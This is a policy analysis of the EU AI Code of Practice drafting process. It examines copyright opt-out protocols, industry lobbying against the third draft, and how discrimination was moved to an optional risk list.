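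The third draft commits signatories to "appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards" against model output that infringes copyright by reproducing training content. It drops the word "repeatedly" and the term "memorisation", which the chair had described as a technical term with no legal definition. Open-source providers must warn users in the model's documentation that infringing uses are prohibited.

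Publishing a summary of the copyright policy remained voluntary. COMMUNIA thought the final Code had left out all public disclosure commitments, while Slaughter and May thought signatories had to publish information about their crawlers. The AI Office's later interpretation supports the law firm. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, at a meeting that July, the AI Office told signatories they must publish the information and automatically notify rightsholders of updates. The final Code therefore largely restored the crawler disclosure commitment that the third draft had removed.

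### Still no agreed list of opt-outs

The absolute commitment on other opt-outs covers only protocols that have been adopted by a standards organisation or generally agreed at EU level. The Commission began consulting on a list of qualifying protocols in December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*, it plans to publish the list after workshops and review it at least every two years.

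The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We*, by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports that the consultation evaluated seven protocols and found strong disagreement. By September the Commission had delayed the second workshop, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology industry blog.

That post opposes all seven. It concentrates on two that had drawn particular attention from the Commission: TDMRep, a protocol specifically for opting out of text and data mining, and CAWG, which attaches information to individual files. The German coalition had presented TDMRep as a specification of the World Wide Web Consortium, the body behind many web standards. The industry post replies that French publishers developed it in one of the consortium's community groups and that it is not an official standard. It adds that websites routinely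 strip information from files, which is a serious problem for any opt-out attached to an image.

CEPIC (2026) nevertheless wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which has carried rights information inside image files for more than 20 years. The two positions are hard to reconcile because picture agencies need a signal that stays with the image when it leaves their websites.

The industry post also criticises the Commission for excluding technology trade associations from the workshops. But companies that had signed the Code were invited by default, so AI developers could still take part.

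Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), dated 19 October, still listed "No agreed standard" among the problems with opt-outs. Robots.txt therefore remains the only protocol that signatories are clearly bound to follow. Creative Commons proposed a standard and an EU registry of opt-outs. The European Commission has also been studying a registry, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). This registry would use digital fingerprints to recognise a work from its content, so an opt-out could still apply after a website had stripped the file's metadata.

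## Did industry pressure weaken the draft?

Industry pressure probably did weaken parts of the third draft. The strongest evidence is that Google and Microsoft wanted large-scale illegal discrimination taken off the list of risks that providers must assess, and the third draft made assessing it optional. The drafters also cut back the checks on third-party datasets, which both companies had opposed. But they turned down other requests from industry, and campaigners for users' rights also supported some of the changes that companies wanted. The public evidence does not show how the drafters made their decisions.

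### The campaigners' case

The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl made this charge most fully in *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation they published on 30 April 2025. They argued that big technology companies had better access to the drafters than anyone else and lobbied successfully for a much weaker Code.

Their evidence consisted of interviews with participants and confidential lobby papers. In one paper, Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". Google and Microsoft sent papers to EU member states objecting to the copyright measures on third-party datasets and lawful access, which they said would "reverse the burden of proof in relation to copyright law". The employers' federation BusinessEurope told a Swedish ministry that copyright was the "make or break" chapter.

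Some companies also threatened not to sign. Meta's top lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the text changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on whether it would. These threats gave the companies leverage because a voluntary code is of little use if the largest developers reject it. One civil society representative told the investigators that the companies would not get everything, "but enough to get them to sign".

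The papers are good evidence of what the companies wanted, but the interviews are weaker evidence of what the companies achieved, because several interviewees were anonymous and most of the named ones came from groups that wanted a stricter Code. One of these groups, the European Writers' Council, endorsed the findings in *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025). The investigation quotes none of the thirteen drafters, and the Commission had not replied by publication.

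The campaigners also misread one of the copyright measures. They wrote that the ban on copyright-infringing uses of a model had become a duty to make "reasonable efforts" against infringing output. Measure I.2.5 of the European Commission's third draft keeps the ban, except for open-source models, and separately requires "reasonable efforts" to limit memorisation.

Their broader claim that "Prohibitions became suggestions" doesn't fit every measure either. The ban on bypassing paywalls, for example, was new in the third draft.

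### Access to the drafters

The campaigners cite a list of companies invited to the model providers' workshops with the chairs. Fifteen of the companies, nearly half, were from the US. About 350 other organisations took part only in working group meetings and plenaries, where they had to submit questions in advance through an online tool and vote on them. The AI Office normally considered the ten questions with the most votes. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments. Sources told the campaigners that they had never received the minutes of the provider workshops, despite a commitment to share them.

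Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible.

Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied any "structural favouring" and said that all participants could engage "through the same channels", according to Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*. The claim about channels is hard to accept, since the European Commission's third draft itself lists "provider workshops" as a feature of the drafting process.

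A better defence of the arrangement is that providers would have to carry out the Code, while the AI Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the campaigners that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise for this reason. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders heavily outweighed model developers. Other stakeholders did heavily outnumber developers, but they did not have greater access to the chairs.

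Unequal access cannot by itself explain why the third draft was weaker than the second. The European Commission's second draft already listed provider workshops but still contained the measures companies disliked most.

The campaigners also objected to the consultants who supported the AI Office: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank whose members include large technology companies. In June 2025 they complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that Wavestone and Intellera had a commercial interest in the rules (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). Wavestone had agreed to help deploy Microsoft's Copilot in French companies, and Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services. In a 2020 case, the Ombudsman had warned about awarding policy contracts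 to firms with a stake in the market concerned.

Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the campaigners that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, although they may be politically problematic. Insiders said the consultants managed stakeholders, handled communications and prepared meetings. They also reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. This last task gave them the most room for influence, because a summary can affect which objections the drafters notice. But the complaint concerned the award of a contract, and the campaigners did not identify any clause that the consultants had changed.

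### Pressure before and after 11 March

Only pressure applied before 11 March 2025 could have influenced the third draft, and there was a lot of it. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) write in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that Meta announced in February that it would not sign the code. That month, US Vice President JD Vance warned European governments at an AI summit in Paris against "tightening the screws" on American technology companies. The Trump administration also threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined these companies.

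Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology policy, promised at the Paris summit that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The drafters were independent, but they had reason to take her promise seriously because the Commission had to approve their text. The promise is the clearest sign that political pressure had reached the Commission before the third draft came out.

In an April letter, the US mission to the EU called the Code excessively burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act. This was the US government's best-known intervention, but it could not have weakened the third draft, which was published in March.

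In June, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati criticised the access given to a few leading US companies, which they said had received bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version of the text. Some of this access could have affected the final Code, but not the third draft, which had come out in March.

### Google's requests compared with the draft

The German parliament's lobby register contains a two-page paper on the second draft, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*. The paper does not name its author, but Google Germany's entry in the register, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle* (2025), lists it as sent to the German finance ministry on 17 February 2025, about three weeks before the third draft. The table compares the paper's main requests with what the drafters did.

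| Google's request | Third draft | Result |
|---|---|---|
| "Reasonable efforts" when checking third-party datasets | Reasonable efforts, but only to find out whether crawlers obeyed robots.txt | Met, with a much narrower duty |
| "Reasonable efforts" on opt-outs | Robots.txt still binding; "best efforts" on other protocols, but fewer of them covered | Standard refused, scope partly met |
| No copyright effects outside the EU | Recital on training abroad deleted, but the same principle remains in the AI Act | Mostly refused |
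| Size bands instead of exact counts | Band added, but total number of parameters still required | Partly met |
| Less detail on training hardware and energy | Hardware location, energy mix and emissions dropped; computation and energy use kept | Partly met |
| Less detail on training data | Share from each source dropped; collection, processing and treatment of harmful content kept | Partly met |
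| KPIs tied to objectives | All KPIs deleted | More than requested |
| No mandatory third-party risk assessments | Requirement kept | Refused |
| A risk list limited to what providers can mitigate in the model itself | Discrimination made optional | Partly met |

The phrase "reasonable efforts" in Google's request on datasets can mislead, because the second draft already set largely the same standard, asking for "reasonable and proportionate efforts" at each step of the dataset check. The company gained a reduction in the checking itself.

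In its paper, Google seems to ask for KPIs that set an objective without prescribing how to reach it, though the sentence is missing a verb. The paper contains no request to delete all KPIs. The drafters said they had sharpened the reporting commitments, although Google had complained that frequent reports would keep essential staff from their work.

Several of these matches are close, but they do not prove that this paper had any effect. Google sent it to a German ministry a month after the deadline for written feedback on the second draft. The paper could still have reached the drafters indirectly, since they met representatives of member states. Google had also lobbied earlier. Its register entry lists a 102-page document, possibly a copy of its formal feedback, sent to the economics ministry on 15 January, the day of the deadline.

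### How discrimination became optional

The second draft committed signatories to treat five risks as systemic: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large-scale manipulation, large-scale illegal discrimination, and loss of human oversight. They also had to consider additional risks on a second list. The third draft moved discrimination to the second list and described the risks there as being for "potential consideration".

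Google and Microsoft had both asked for this change, in identical wording, in the papers that the campaigners saw. The campaigners concluded that the two companies had coordinated their positions, but the wording could also have come from a shared source such as a trade association.

In its response to the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil society group, asked the drafters to remove the words "large-scale" and "illegal" so that the risk category would cover more cases (CDT, 2024). The second draft kept both words, and the third made the whole category optional.

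Under the third draft, a provider had to examine the risk of discrimination only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. Suppose banks use a model to screen loan applications and it unfairly rejects people from one ethnic group. The provider could argue that it did not have to examine this risk because weaker models show the same bias, so the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities.

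On 25 March, a group of current and former members of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act wrote to Virkkunen. In the letter, which Fortune (2025) published, they called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow the law through a code of practice and warned that providers with extreme political positions could distort elections. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that they also urged Virkkunen to reject the Code if necessary.

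Brando Benifei, the first signatory, told Fortune that he thought there was pressure from the United States, but he gave no evidence that it had caused the change. After meeting the AI Office's experts, he was optimistic that the drafters could still reverse the change.

Civil society organisations also wrote to Virkkunen, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. They objected that measures against privacy violations and child sexual abuse material were voluntary, and that the draft shifted responsibility for risk assessment to downstream providers. Reporters Without Borders, which had raised concerns about deepfakes and propaganda, left the process. Other groups stayed because they feared the Code would be even weaker if they left.

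The members of parliament wrote that assessing various risks to fundamental rights and democracy was "now suddenly entirely voluntary". This was true of discrimination, but the second draft had already put privacy violations and child sexual abuse material on the second list. However, the third draft no longer committed signatories to considering everything on that list.

The Commission told Fortune that it would not take a position until the final draft. Marietje Schaake, one of the drafters, noted the letter's suggestions and said the drafters looked forward to further discussion. In the comments Fortune quoted, neither explained the change.

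CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) attributes the draft's treatment of discrimination to a narrow reading of the AI Act. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. The second draft had linked manipulation to such capabilities but discrimination to "model propensities", or tendencies in how a model behaves. A strict reading would therefore threaten discrimination's place on the risk list before manipulation's. The AI Office had also warned in the second draft that the risk lists might belong in its own guidelines, so the lists were already in question before companies responded to that draft.

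But the same definition also refers to harm to fundamental rights, and CDT points out that Recital 110 of the Act mentions bias and discrimination. The drafters had included discrimination in the first two drafts under the same law, so the legal text alone does not explain the change. Companies were arguing at the time that the Code went beyond the Act, and this may have persuaded the drafters to read the Act more narrowly.

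### Other reasons for the changes

The drafters' stated aim of simplifying the Code can explain why they merged measures and perhaps why they dropped the KPIs. It does not explain why they moved discrimination from one list of risks to another, since that did not simplify the Code. It also does not fully explain the new dataset measure, because the drafters could have shortened the text and still kept the random samples.

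The limits of the AI Act explain some of the cuts to documentation better than industry pressure does. One such cut was carbon emissions, which the Act does not require providers to report. Google wanted the Code to "respect the boundaries of the AI Act", and on emissions it had a good legal argument. The drafters might have made the same cut without any lobbying.

Others besides companies wanted changes on copyright. COMMUNIA also welcomed the new wording on lawful access and infringing output, so these changes are poor evidence that the drafters gave in to industry.

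COMMUNIA saw AI providers' influence in the loss of public information about copyright compliance. It pointed to a separate consultation on the public summary of training data, in which providers had opposed naming any of the web domains they had scraped.

Some of the rightsholders' complaints also predated the third draft. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, said the "same problems" had existed since the first draft. In *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*, Kroet quotes him objecting to "best efforts" as a standard, because copyright law requires companies to have lawful access, not just try to get it. His criticism applied to the drafters' whole approach to copyright, which they had chosen before Meta and Google threatened not to sign.

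### Industry's view

Industry groups acknowledged that the third draft had improved, but they wanted further changes. Boniface de Champris of CCIA, a technology lobby group, said in March that it made "limited progress from its highly problematic predecessor". He objected to the copyright and transparency obligations, which he thought would threaten trade secrets, and to external risk assessments. DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, found the draft "somewhat improved" but complained that it still required third-party assessments before and after a model's release, which the AI Act does not require.

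*Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, the industry paper in the German register, similarly welcomed "several improvements" and called for further simplification. All three were still trying to influence the final text, so they had little reason to sound satisfied.

CCIA was still unhappy in July. In CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025), de Champris called the final Code disproportionate and said the copyright section "has worsened", citing the handling of complaints and vague processes for developing new opt-outs. The final Code did make several copyright commitments stricter, and US companies' late access to the text did not prevent this.

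Google announced on 30 July that it would sign. Agence Europe's *Google and xAI announce they will adhere to AI Code of Practice* quotes Google as saying that the final version "comes closer" to supporting Europe's economic goals, though the company was still concerned about departures from EU copyright law. *Google will sign up to EU's AI Code despite concerns* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Meta was by then the only large US technology company that had said it would not sign.
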